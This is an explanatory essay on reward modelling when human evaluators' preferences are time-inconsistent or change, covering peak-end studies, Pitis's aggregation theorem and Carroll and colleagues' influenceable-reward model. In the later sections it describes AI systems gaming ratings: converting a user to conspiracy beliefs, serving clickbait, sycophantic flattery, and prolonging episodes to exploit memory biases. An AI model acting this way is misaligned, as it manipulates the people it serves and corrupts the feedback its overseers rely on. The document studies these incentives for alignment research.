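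Loewenstein and Prelec tested separability more directly by asking 51 museum visitors in Chicago to plan five Saturday nights. If they were to eat at home on the other four, 88% wanted a French dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 51% wanted the French dinner on the first. The lobster dinner was the same in both plans, so it could not change the choice of anyone with separable preferences, but at least 39% of the visitors changed their answer because of it.

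Loewenstein and Prelec explain this by proposing that people like improvement and dislike unevenness. In their model, a person compares her enjoyment so far, at each point in a sequence, with what she would have had if the total were spread evenly. The gap is the even-spread amount minus the actual amount, so it is positive when the best is still to come. The value of a sequence is its total enjoyment, plus a multiple of the sum of the gaps, minus a multiple of the sum of their absolute sizes. Suppose the multiples are 0.2 and 0.3, a French dinner is worth 1 and a lobster dinner 2, and there are three weekends.

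| Sequence | Total | Sum of gaps | Sum of their sizes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Home, French, home | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Home, French, lobster | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

Without the lobster she puts the French dinner in the middle, and with it she moves the French dinner to the start.

These motives seem to apply only to events that people see as belonging together. Another 48 visitors had to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and one with friends they liked. When the two weekends were consecutive, 90% wanted to see the aunt first. Only 52% did when one visit was this weekend and the other was in six months, but 83% did when the visits were on consecutive weekends six months away. An evaluator would probably treat the steps of one repair as a sequence, and two repairs a month apart as separate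 events. If so, the reward model's memory may only need to go back to the start of the current task.

### A better end

People sometimes prefer an unpleasant episode with more pain to one with less. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

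The students had reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Their discomfort was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials and fell by 2.65 points on average during the extra half-minute of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, six chose the short one. In a repeat where people didn't report their discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

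Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely neglect its duration, a pattern now called the peak-end rule. An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman is closer to an evaluator's work, because people judged someone else's discomfort from a written series of ratings taken every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second only adds five more minutes of discomfort. Averaging the peak and the end gives 8 for the first series and 6 for the second, which matches their judgment, while the sums, 15 and 19, rank the second as worse.

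A reward model that reproduced such judgements would teach an agent to follow a failure with something mild and pointless. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just spent a minute in the cold water would turn down a dry towel to stay in for the warmer half-minute.

Memories do have consequences, though. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors left the instrument still for a short time at the end of some colonoscopies. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. But Armitage argues that doctors who prolong pain for this purpose without telling patients fail to respect their autonomy, and nobody knows whether the effect would persist if patients were told. The same objection would apply to an agent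 that arranged its endings to improve its ratings.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall judgements. Duration had essentially no effect. However, the plain average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well as peak-end scores did. The evidence against the idea that people add up the moments is therefore stronger than the evidence that peaks and ends are special, because an average, unlike a sum, stays the same when a steady episode lasts twice as long.

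Some experiments find no peak-end rule. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule predicts that a good gift followed by a lesser one should please people less than the good gift alone, and no age group showed this. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in three countries where people's judgments of an ordinary day followed the duration-weighted average of its moments and were largely unaffected by the end. It also cites evidence that the rule weakens when people judge an experience several weeks later. However, *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, a brief laboratory study of a word-learning app, found that the peak-end average predicted learners' overall feelings better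 than the mean did.

Duration neglect has exceptions. In *Sensitivity to the Duration of Negative Experiences in Retrospective Evaluations and Decisions*, people looked at unpleasant pictures for between one and ten minutes. They rated longer sessions as worse and wanted more money to repeat them, and neither effect had changed two weeks later.

### The form of the question

How much people prefer improving sequences depends heavily on how researchers ask. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, point out that nearly every earlier study had people choose between sequences or rate several of them, which draws attention to whether each one rises or falls. They tried other methods as well. Students read about three days of unpleasant tasks (an electric shock with a blood test, holding a hand in ice water, and counting words). When they chose an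 order, 73% wanted the worst day first. When other students named the payment they would require, they asked for the same amount for either order.

Changing the form of the question even reversed people's preferences about when to eat three ounces of ketchup. Of the people who chose a date, 81% wanted to get it over with that day. Of those who set a price for each date, only 14% asked for less money to eat it that day than later. In another task, students were offered $1,000 now and asked how much they would need in a year to make the pair of payments as attractive as $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. Anyone who liked improvement for its own sake should have asked for less than $2,000, but only 4 of 181 did, and the average demand was $2,711.

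A taste for improvement also doesn't seem to be a stable trait. When people spread 30 massages and 30 headaches over eight years, how early they took the massages was almost unrelated to how early they took the headaches. *Preference for increasing wages* likewise finds no relationship between liking rising payments and liking other improving sequences.

This matters for reward models because their feedback is usually a choice between two clips or transcripts, and a preference for improvement shows up most in such comparisons. Suppose two coding agents reach the same result with the same number of errors, but one struggles early and the other struggles late. Evaluators who compare the transcripts may favour the first, yet be willing to pay the same for either. A developer could test for this by asking some evaluators to price each run separately. If the preference disappears, it came from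 the way the question was asked rather than from how evaluators value the work.

### Habits and recursive utility

Economists had reasons of their own to give up the plain sum. In models of *habit formation*, people judge what they get against what they are used to. Suppose an evaluator's reward for a week of help is

$$r_t = \sqrt{x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}x_{t-1}},$$

where x is the quality of the help. Compare two fortnights, one with quality 4 and then 6, and the other with 8 and then 5. If she had no help the week before, the first is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and the second about 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, so she prefers the modest start that improves. If she had quality 8 the week before, the first is worth 0 + 2 = 2 and the second 2 + 1 = 3. Her ranking of the future depends on her past, which violates Koopmans's non-complementarity. She can still be time consistent, because her later self will have the same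 habits her earlier self expected. Kareen Rozen gave axioms for a general model of this kind in 2010. The developer's remedy is the one for the wine drinker: include last week's quality in the description of the current situation.

*Recursive utility* gives up something else. David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed in 1978 how a consistent person can care about when she learns the outcome of a gamble, even if the knowledge is of no use to her. Ordinary expected utility treats a gamble resolved today and the same gamble resolved next month as equally good, and they dropped that requirement. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin built the best-known version in 1989:

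$$V_t = \left[(1-\delta)\,c_t^{\,\rho} + \delta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}^{\,\alpha}\right]\right)^{\rho/\alpha}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here c is what she gets in a period and δ is her discount factor. The number ρ describes how willing she is to accept ups and downs over time, and α describes how willing she is to accept risk. When ρ and α are equal, she chooses as an ordinary discounter would.

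For example, suppose ρ = 1 and α = ½, and ignore the weights, so that value is the current reward plus $(\mathbb{E}\sqrt{V})^2$. An agent will deliver a report worth 9, and later an integration that is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing. If the evaluator learns how the integration turned out only at the end, the plan is worth 9 + (½·4)² = 13. If a test reveals the outcome before the report, the total is equally likely to be 25 or 9, and the plan is worth (½·5 + ½·3)² = 16. The expected sum of rewards is 17 in both cases.

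Unlike habits, this kind of utility depends only on the future, so computing it requires no record of the past. Much human feedback cannot reveal it, because when nothing is uncertain, the Epstein-Zin formula ranks courses of action exactly as a discounted sum does. Evaluators who compare finished transcripts see gambles only after they are resolved, so their comparisons cannot reveal whether they would have wanted to know the outcomes sooner.

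### The Procrastinator's Peril

The argument in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) concerns people with none of these tastes. In his example, an agent can either work or play each day. A day of play earns 0.5 under the play standard, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 under the work standard, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan under each standard and adds the results.

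| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.5 + 0.9·3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81·3 | 3.18 |

Playing today adds 0.5 but takes away 0.30, because it delays all the work by a day. Seen from today, playing again tomorrow would add only 0.25 and take away 0.27, so the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, playing that day again adds 0.5 and takes away 0.30, so the agent plays again. It puts off work every day and ends up following the plan it values least, at 1.00.

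This agent is naïve in the sense of the previous section, but neither of its standards is hyperbolic. Each one discounts at a constant rate and would be consistent on its own. The agent is inconsistent because it adds them up afresh each day.

### An impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no choice of reward and discount factor for the combined agent can avoid this. His theorem concerns four conditions. Every objective, and the combination, must obey the axioms of expected utility. Each must also be dynamically consistent, as in his 2019 paper. If all the objectives are indifferent between two prospects, the combination must be too. The method of combining objectives must work for any set of them and give each some influence. No combined preference meets all four conditions when there are at least three policies that are not mixtures of one another.

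The proof starts from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Given expected utility and the indifference condition, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. For two objectives, call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Suppose the agent takes some action and will then follow one of two policies. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the amounts by which each objective favours the first policy once the action is over. By consistency, the differences before the action are $\gamma_1 D_1$ and $\gamma_2 D_2$, since the reward for the action itself is the same under both policies and cancels.

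There are two ways to work out how strongly the combined preference favours the first policy before the action. One can discount each difference and then add them, or add them and then discount at the combined rate $\gamma_\Sigma$. The answers have to agree:

$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2).$$

If two policies are equally good under the first objective but not under the second, then $D_1$ is zero and the equation reduces to $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$. Swapping the objectives' roles gives $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_1$. So the two discount factors must be equal, which contradicts the requirement that the method work for any objectives. Such policies are easy to construct. If the first objective ranks one policy between two others, some random mixture of those two is as good as the middle one under that objective, but usually not under the second.

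Stéphane Zuber had reached a similar result in economics in 2011. He showed that a planner who respects unanimous preferences, ignores the past and stays time consistent must add up individual utilities that are themselves sums over time. If the planner's preferences are also stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

A developer might avoid this problem by giving every objective the same discount rate. Pitis mentions this possibility but leaves open whether any rate is the right one. Imposing one would override at least some evaluators' own time preferences. He also notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities, which adds a difficulty when evaluators disagree about what an agent's action will lead to.

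### One number per objective

The indifference condition and consistency are compatible if the weights can change over time. Pitis shows that after each step, the weight of every objective should shrink by that objective's own discount factor. The agent does not have to store its whole history for this. It needs one number per objective, which starts at 1 and changes by the rule

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}.$$

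Suppose the combined factor is 0.9. After the first day, the weight on work is still 1, and the weight on play is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. On the second day, play adds only 0.56 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28, which is less than the 0.30 the agent loses by playing. The agent therefore works, as it had planned, and the weight on play keeps falling.

Pitis describes the resulting reward as non-Markovian because the same action in the same situation now earns different amounts. In this example, though, the agent only needs to track how many steps have passed. With constant discount factors, each evaluator's weight depends only on that number, so the agent is the resolute one of the previous section. When the discount factors vary with the action, the agent must also remember what it did. If a week of waiting discounts one evaluator's future more than a week of testing does, her weight afterwards depends on whether the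 agent waited or tested.

The theorem does not determine the combined factor. Choosing 0.9, or making the weights add up to 1, changes how values compare across situations, and Pitis warns against accepting a choice just because it seems to work.

### Pooled feedback

Reward models usually learn from many people at once, and these people differ in patience. Suppose half the evaluators discount at 0.9 per step and half at 0.5. If a developer averages their valuations, a reward after *t* steps has the weight

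$$d(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9^t + 0.5^t).$$

The average weights are 1, 0.70, 0.53, 0.43, and so on, which is not exponential because the percentage lost shrinks with each step. The first step of delay removes 30% of the value, the second removes 24% of what remains, and the third removes 19%. By the eleventh step the loss is about 10%, because the impatient half gives almost no weight to rewards that distant.

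This pooled evaluator reverses her preferences although nobody in the pool does. Given a choice between 10 points now and 13 points one step later, the patient evaluators value the later reward at 11.7 and wait, while the impatient ones value it at 6.5 and take the 10. The pool values it at the average, 9.1, and also takes the 10. If both rewards come ten steps later, the pool waits for the 13.

The same thing happens in comparison data, where developers pool answers instead of valuations. If each evaluator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, 44% of all answers favour waiting when the first reward is immediate, and 57% do when both rewards are ten steps further away. A developer who fitted a single discount function to these answers could conclude that the evaluators discount hyperbolically, although the data came from two groups of consistent people. The developer can avoid this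 error by recording who gave each answer and estimating each person's patience separately, if each person gives enough answers.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that if people who share a stream of outcomes discount at different rates, any way of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences must be either time inconsistent or dictatorial. They had shown a year earlier that adding up the utilities always produces a bias towards the present. In their laboratory experiments, about three quarters of the people choosing on behalf of a group showed this bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

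A single evaluator can also combine different discount rates, as the procrastinator does. A developer can do the same by adding together a reward for quick replies and a reward for maintainable code, then training on the total with one γ. Pitis extends his result to agents that choose each option with probability proportional to how good it seems, as language models roughly do, and finds that for practical purposes the same problem arises.

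### The first day as dictator

The repaired agent keeps to the plan that was best on the first day, whatever the evaluators prefer later. If patient evaluators have a discount factor of 0.9 and impatient ones have 0.5, the impatient evaluators' weight falls to 0.3% of the patient evaluators' after ten days. On the first day, the impatient evaluators would have accepted this, because they cared very little about what would happen ten days later. When that day comes, they care about it as much as they ever cared about the present, but the agent gives their preferences almost no weight.

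Giving a positive weight to the person choosing at each date may seem fairer, but over an infinite future the weights must shrink towards zero for the total to stay finite. With bounded utilities, some finite number of early dates then determines the choice. The agent could instead follow the unchanging rule that does best on average over the long run. In the example, it would then work for ever, at a value of 3.00. Playing on the first day would raise the value to 3.20 for the person choosing now without making later ones worse off. Economists already knew that, in general, a rule cannot both treat all generations equally and accept every change that benefits some without harming others.

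Pitis proposes a compromise that he calls *historical discounting*. After each step, the agent mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that objective *i* would have if the agent started again today. At η = 1 the starting weights determine all later ones, and at η = 0 the agent starts again at every step. For values in between, the influence of old commitments fades over time. With a combined factor of 0.9 and η = 0.95, the impatient evaluators' weight settles at about 11% of the patient evaluators' weight instead of falling to zero.

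He tests this on a procrastinator whose taste gradually shifts over ten days, from wanting to play now to wanting a day of play every so often.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
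| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the agent loses almost nothing by its first-day preferences and still adopts the new taste in the end. The compromise works so well because those preferences give little weight to the distant future, when the new taste takes over. But the new taste takes 50 days to have any effect, which may be too slow for someone who has wanted an occasional day off since day ten. The axioms don't determine η. Resetting the agent's weights every N steps is simpler but does worse in the original example, because the agent plays again at each reset.

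### Reward models with a memory

A chatbot's reward model already accounts for the order of events within a response. This is harder to do for agents that need a reward at each step. In 2022, Joseph Early and colleagues built a reward model for such agents using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and trained it on labels for whole trajectories. An agent trained on these rewards can receive the network's internal state as part of its input, much as Pitis's agent receives its weights.

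The *Preference Transformer*, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the total in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum. Each step's reward can depend on the steps before it, and the model learns how much each step counts towards the evaluator's choice. From real human comparisons, it learned control tasks on which earlier methods had failed. The weights show which moments swayed the evaluators. Like the students in the cold-water experiment, evaluators may be swayed by moments they would not defend as especially important.

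Learning a reward that depends on history also takes far more data. If there are ten kinds of step, a reward that depends only on the current step consists of ten numbers, while one that may depend on the entire history of a five-step task consists of more than 100,000. Neural networks reduce the data needed by giving similar histories similar scores, but they still have to be trained on enough histories to learn which differences matter. Pitis's method needs much less data because the theory specifies what the agent must remember.

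In Bowling and colleagues' construction, each step earns whatever it adds to the score so far. The peak-end score is −8 after discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8, and it rises to −6 after a further rating of 4, so an agent rewarded this way earns 2 points for causing five more minutes of discomfort.

A developer could look for such cases by adapting the dry towel example. When evaluators rate a transcript above a shorter one with the same beginning, the developer could show only that beginning to a different group and ask whether the agent should stop there or carry on with the remaining steps. If most of them would stop it, the evaluators rated the longer transcript higher because of how people remember episodes, and the reward model should not learn from that comparison.

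## The case for treating evaluators' preferences as changing

A hyperbolic discounter's discount function determines when she will change her mind, and a diner who likes variety changes hers because of what she ate yesterday. A developer who knew their discount functions and tastes could predict both changes. But people also change in ways that no single day's answers reveal. They learn something, start a new job, or spend six months talking to an AI assistant, and then answer the same question differently in autumn than they did in spring, which violates time invariance.

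On this view, assuming a fixed reward function is a more basic error than choosing the wrong discount function. Discounting and separability concern how to value a course of action by an evaluator's standards. If her standards change, the developer first has to decide which ones to use, and an agent that talks to her every day may itself be changing them.

### A reward function for each state of mind

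Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal model, the *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Theirs has a family of them, $R_\theta$, where θ is the evaluator's state of mind and covers whatever affects her judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. After each action, the situation s and the state of mind θ can both change, with probabilities

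$$T(s_{t+1},\, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, \theta_t,\, a_t).$$

The action $a_t$ appears in this formula, so what the agent does now can affect the standards the evaluator later uses to judge it. The same event can earn different rewards under different values of θ, so the agent has no definite goal until somebody decides which θ to use in scoring each step. If one policy is best by every standard the evaluator could come to hold, the choice of θ makes no difference. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases *normatively ambiguous*.

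They define $R_\theta$ as whatever a state-of-the-art method of reward learning would infer from a person in state θ. This definition makes no claim about what she truly wants. It also means that a hungry or misinformed evaluator counts as having a different reward function whenever the method can't separate hunger or false beliefs from preferences.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Their main example has one user, Bob, and an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his original self at the next step. His ratings depend on which state he is in:

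| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob has preferences about the whole future. The original Bob wants the system to never show him such content, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer wants the system to always show it, even if he stops believing.

Suppose the system runs for ten steps, starting with original Bob. The scores depend on whose ratings the developer adds up:

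| Standards used | Never show it | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's, throughout | 100 | −1,000 |
| The believer's, throughout | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those Bob holds at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Those Bob holds at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Scoring each step by Bob's current standards rewards the system for changing them, even though it seems respectful because he is the one living through each step. The system loses 100 once, while he still objects, and earns 100 at each of the nine later steps. Nobody has to program it to change his standards, because his reactions are part of the environment and training finds whatever raises the total. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because they add up clicks and other engagement from users as they are at each moment.

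A defender of this objective could accept the result and argue that, if the ratings are right, Bob is better off as a believer and our discomfort is a prejudice about conspiracy theorists. This defence works only if both Bobs' ratings are on a common scale, which is hard to establish. Original Bob could also say that −100 was too mild, given what the first exposure leads to. If he lowers it to −1,000, the system leaves him alone for ten steps. But the believer could then raise his own ratings, and the model has no rule for when these changes should stop.

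Scoring everything by Bob's initial standards protects him if the developer collected his feedback before he saw any of the content. If the developer collected it afterwards, the frozen reward model gives a higher score to Bob's life as a believer, and the system keeps showing him the content. If he happens to come to his senses, the system will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the model every month may not help, because Bob will still be a believer and will endorse what the system is doing.

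Judging an assistant by a person's original standards doesn't even remove its incentive to influence that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to start. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but by his original standards the assistant should keep encouraging him. The resolute agent of the earlier sections has a milder form of the same fault, since it also ignores what people come to want after the first day.

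### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose standards should count. The table lists each one's rule, effect on Bob, and main weakness.

| Objective | How it scores | Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the standards held at that step | Converts him | Pays the agent to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the standards held at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
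| Initial reward | Every step by the standards held at the start | Leaves him as it found him | Locks in old standards |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the standards he would probably have held had the agent done nothing | Leaves him alone | Gives the agent no credit for helping people improve their standards |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the agent may not alter how his standards develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
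| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current standards | Leaves original Bob alone, but keeps a believer believing | Hides later costs and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one chosen set of standards | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every reachable standard rates at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone | Any one standard can veto a policy |

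Final reward has the most plausible rationale of the objectives that convert Bob, since people often judge better in hindsight. It converts him even if the system runs for a single step, because once converted, he will look back on that step and give it 100. Ordinary human feedback resembles this objective, since evaluators judge a response after reading it. A language model can therefore earn a higher rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues interpret sycophancy this way, as chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Fitting a reward model once and then training a long-horizon agent on it is closer to initial reward.

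Three of the objectives compare the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. It is hard to say what doing nothing means for an assistant that someone uses all day. The natural development of a person's standards may also not be worth protecting. Derek's ambition arose without any help, so the natural shifts reward objective still makes him an unhappy poet. A ban on all influence would keep Derek safe, but it would also stop a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job.

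Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (UD stands for unambiguous desirability), which allows only influence that every version of the person would accept. Among the allowed policies, it picks one for which any alternative that is better for some versions is worse for others. For example, it allows maths tutoring that a pupil welcomes both before and after the lessons. But because every version the person could become must accept the influence, the more ways she could change, the less the agent may do. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between excessive caution and contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

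### How far ahead the agent looks

If influencing an evaluator increases reward later, a developer might prevent it by making the agent plan only a few steps ahead. With Bob, this works for up to two steps. Showing him the content twice gives a total reward of −100 + 100 = 0, judged by the standards he holds at each step, while leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so converting him gives the higher reward.

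The discount factor has a similar effect. On an endless task scored by Bob's current standards, converting him is worth −100 + 100γ/(1−γ), and leaving him alone is worth 10/(1−γ). Converting him is worth more whenever γ exceeds 0.55, so an engineer who sets γ to 0.95 to stabilise training also makes changing the user the higher-reward option.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result for cases where nothing is random and the evaluator has two possible sets of standards but cannot return to the first after moving to the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after influence than without it, influencing the evaluator earns more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

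A short horizon also prevents some kinds of influence that take more steps than the agent considers in training, but it can encourage others. Clickbait gets more clicks immediately but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so a system with a one-step horizon always serves it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

An incentive to influence a person can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In another example, influence takes two steps with a reward of -10 each, followed by rewards of 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent with a horizon of one step cannot complete the influence. With a horizon of two to five steps, influence gives a lower total reward than leaving the person alone. With six to fifteen steps it gives a higher total, and from sixteen steps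 on it gives a lower one again. A developer who tested the agent on tasks of five and twenty steps would find no problem at either length, but the incentive would be present if the agent were deployed on tasks of ten steps.

### Could one fixed reward include the state of mind?

The wine drinker's preferences seemed unstable until we included what she drank the day before in the description of her situation. A critic of Carroll and colleagues could similarly propose including θ in the description of the situation. A single fixed reward R(s, θ, a) would then cover both original Bob and the believer, and ordinary reinforcement learning would apply again.

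This is mathematically correct, and Carroll and colleagues prove a stronger version. For any rule that scores complete courses of action, including how the person's standards developed, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. Its states include the entire history, and it gives the whole score as a reward at the last step.

But the construction requires a scoring rule, and the dispute is about which rule to use. Suppose Bob is a believer and the system shows him another video. If the fixed reward for this is 100, the developer has chosen Bob's current standards, which gives the system an incentive to convert him. If it is −100, the developer has chosen original Bob's standards. The wine drinker's case didn't raise this question, because on Monday she already agrees with her Friday self about what a glass on Friday will be worth, given what she drinks on Thursday,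 whereas the two Bobs disagree about the value of the same event. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws the same lesson from this model, that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

A second example casts doubt on whether any formula could decide between a person's earlier and later preferences. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, with tired Diana in place of original Bob. Many people would side with the later Diana but the earlier Bob, yet a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

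One could object that the numbers leave out what matters, which is that exercise restored Diana's energy while propaganda distorted Bob's beliefs. The paper grants that a complete description might separate the cases, but doubts that developers could elicit everything relevant from people. Evaluators might still supply some of that information if developers asked them about the change itself, such as whether they would want an assistant to cause it and by what means. The model represents such preferences only indirectly, and the paper suggests extending it so that people can rate a change from one set of standards to another.

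### How stable judgements are

This matters little in practice if evaluators' standards hardly change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of those pairs came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who passed all the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

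On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They gave the same answer more consistently when nearly everything favoured one patient than when the considerations were more evenly divided.

These rates don't by themselves show that anyone's standards changed, because in the Bradley-Terry model an evaluator with a fixed reward also contradicts herself. If one option scores 1.39 higher than the other, she chooses it only 80% of the time, and she is least consistent when the scores are closest. Keswani and colleagues cite the link between instability and difficulty as evidence that the instability is more than random noise, but a fixed reward with random errors in choice would produce the same link.

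A second measure provides better evidence. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple model of how much weight that person gave to each fact about the patients. They then measured how often the models' predictions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Random mistakes would not produce this decline, because they are as likely after an hour as after a week. But the effect was small, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

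To separate change from noise, Keswani and colleagues divided people by whether their answers were stable and whether their fitted models were:

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Those with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many facts in much the same way, so their changing answers look like noise around a fixed standard. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable changed the weights a lot from session to session. A neural network fitted to each person's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the 147 people who were stable in both. In three of four tests, its errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions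 since training. This suggests real drift, but people were placed in this group partly because their models disagreed between sessions, so some of the apparent drift comes from the grouping itself.

Even a real shift in preferences may not call for a response. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what they care about, or they may have been tired. A developer should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that the two cases can't be told apart from choices alone. Because each session contained the repeated pairs twice, researchers can at least check whether preferences changed between sessions. Someone with an 80% chance of giving her usual answer each time will give two different answers to a repeated question 32% of the time, whether the repeat comes ten minutes or ten days later. If answers differ more often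 between sessions than within a session, that is evidence of change.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied ordinary chatbot use instead. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate some of their conversations at the time, and again when an email suggested that they had acted on the advice. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust changed in 40 pairs, falling in 32 of them. The average fall was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of relevance changed more often, in 54 pairs, but less consistently in one direction.

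With eight people and five kinds of rating, one result at p = 0.045 is weak evidence of a general decline in trust. The interviews are more informative because Gebreegziabher and colleagues used them to ask why ratings had changed. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. Others revised their views after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere.

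In such cases the person's standards probably stayed the same. She wanted accurate answers on both days and knew more on the second. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer the later rating, and they don't have to choose between an earlier and a later self to do so. This study supports asking people again after they have used an answer, but it gives little support to the claim that their values changed. Studies that lasted two weeks can't settle whether values change over months or years.

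### Learning from dated judgements

A developer who expects drift can simply discard old feedback, as Christiano and colleagues did in their Atari experiments. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, fade it out instead. They let the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the date, and estimate its value at the current date T by minimising

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log P_T(A_i \succ B_i),$$

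where $A_i$ is the response that an evaluator preferred on date $t_i$, and $P_T$ is the probability of that choice under the current reward. This γ puts less weight on old evidence, and has nothing to do with how much people value delayed rewards. At γ = 0.95, a judgement counts about 60% as much as one made ten steps later.

Son and colleagues build this weighting into direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model with artificial drift over 100 time steps. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about world affairs moved gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. The weighted method predicted current preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the standard method. When most of the labels switched suddenly and late, the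 gap reached up to 20 percentage points. When preferences didn't drift, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date of each judgement to the standard method's input hardly helped.

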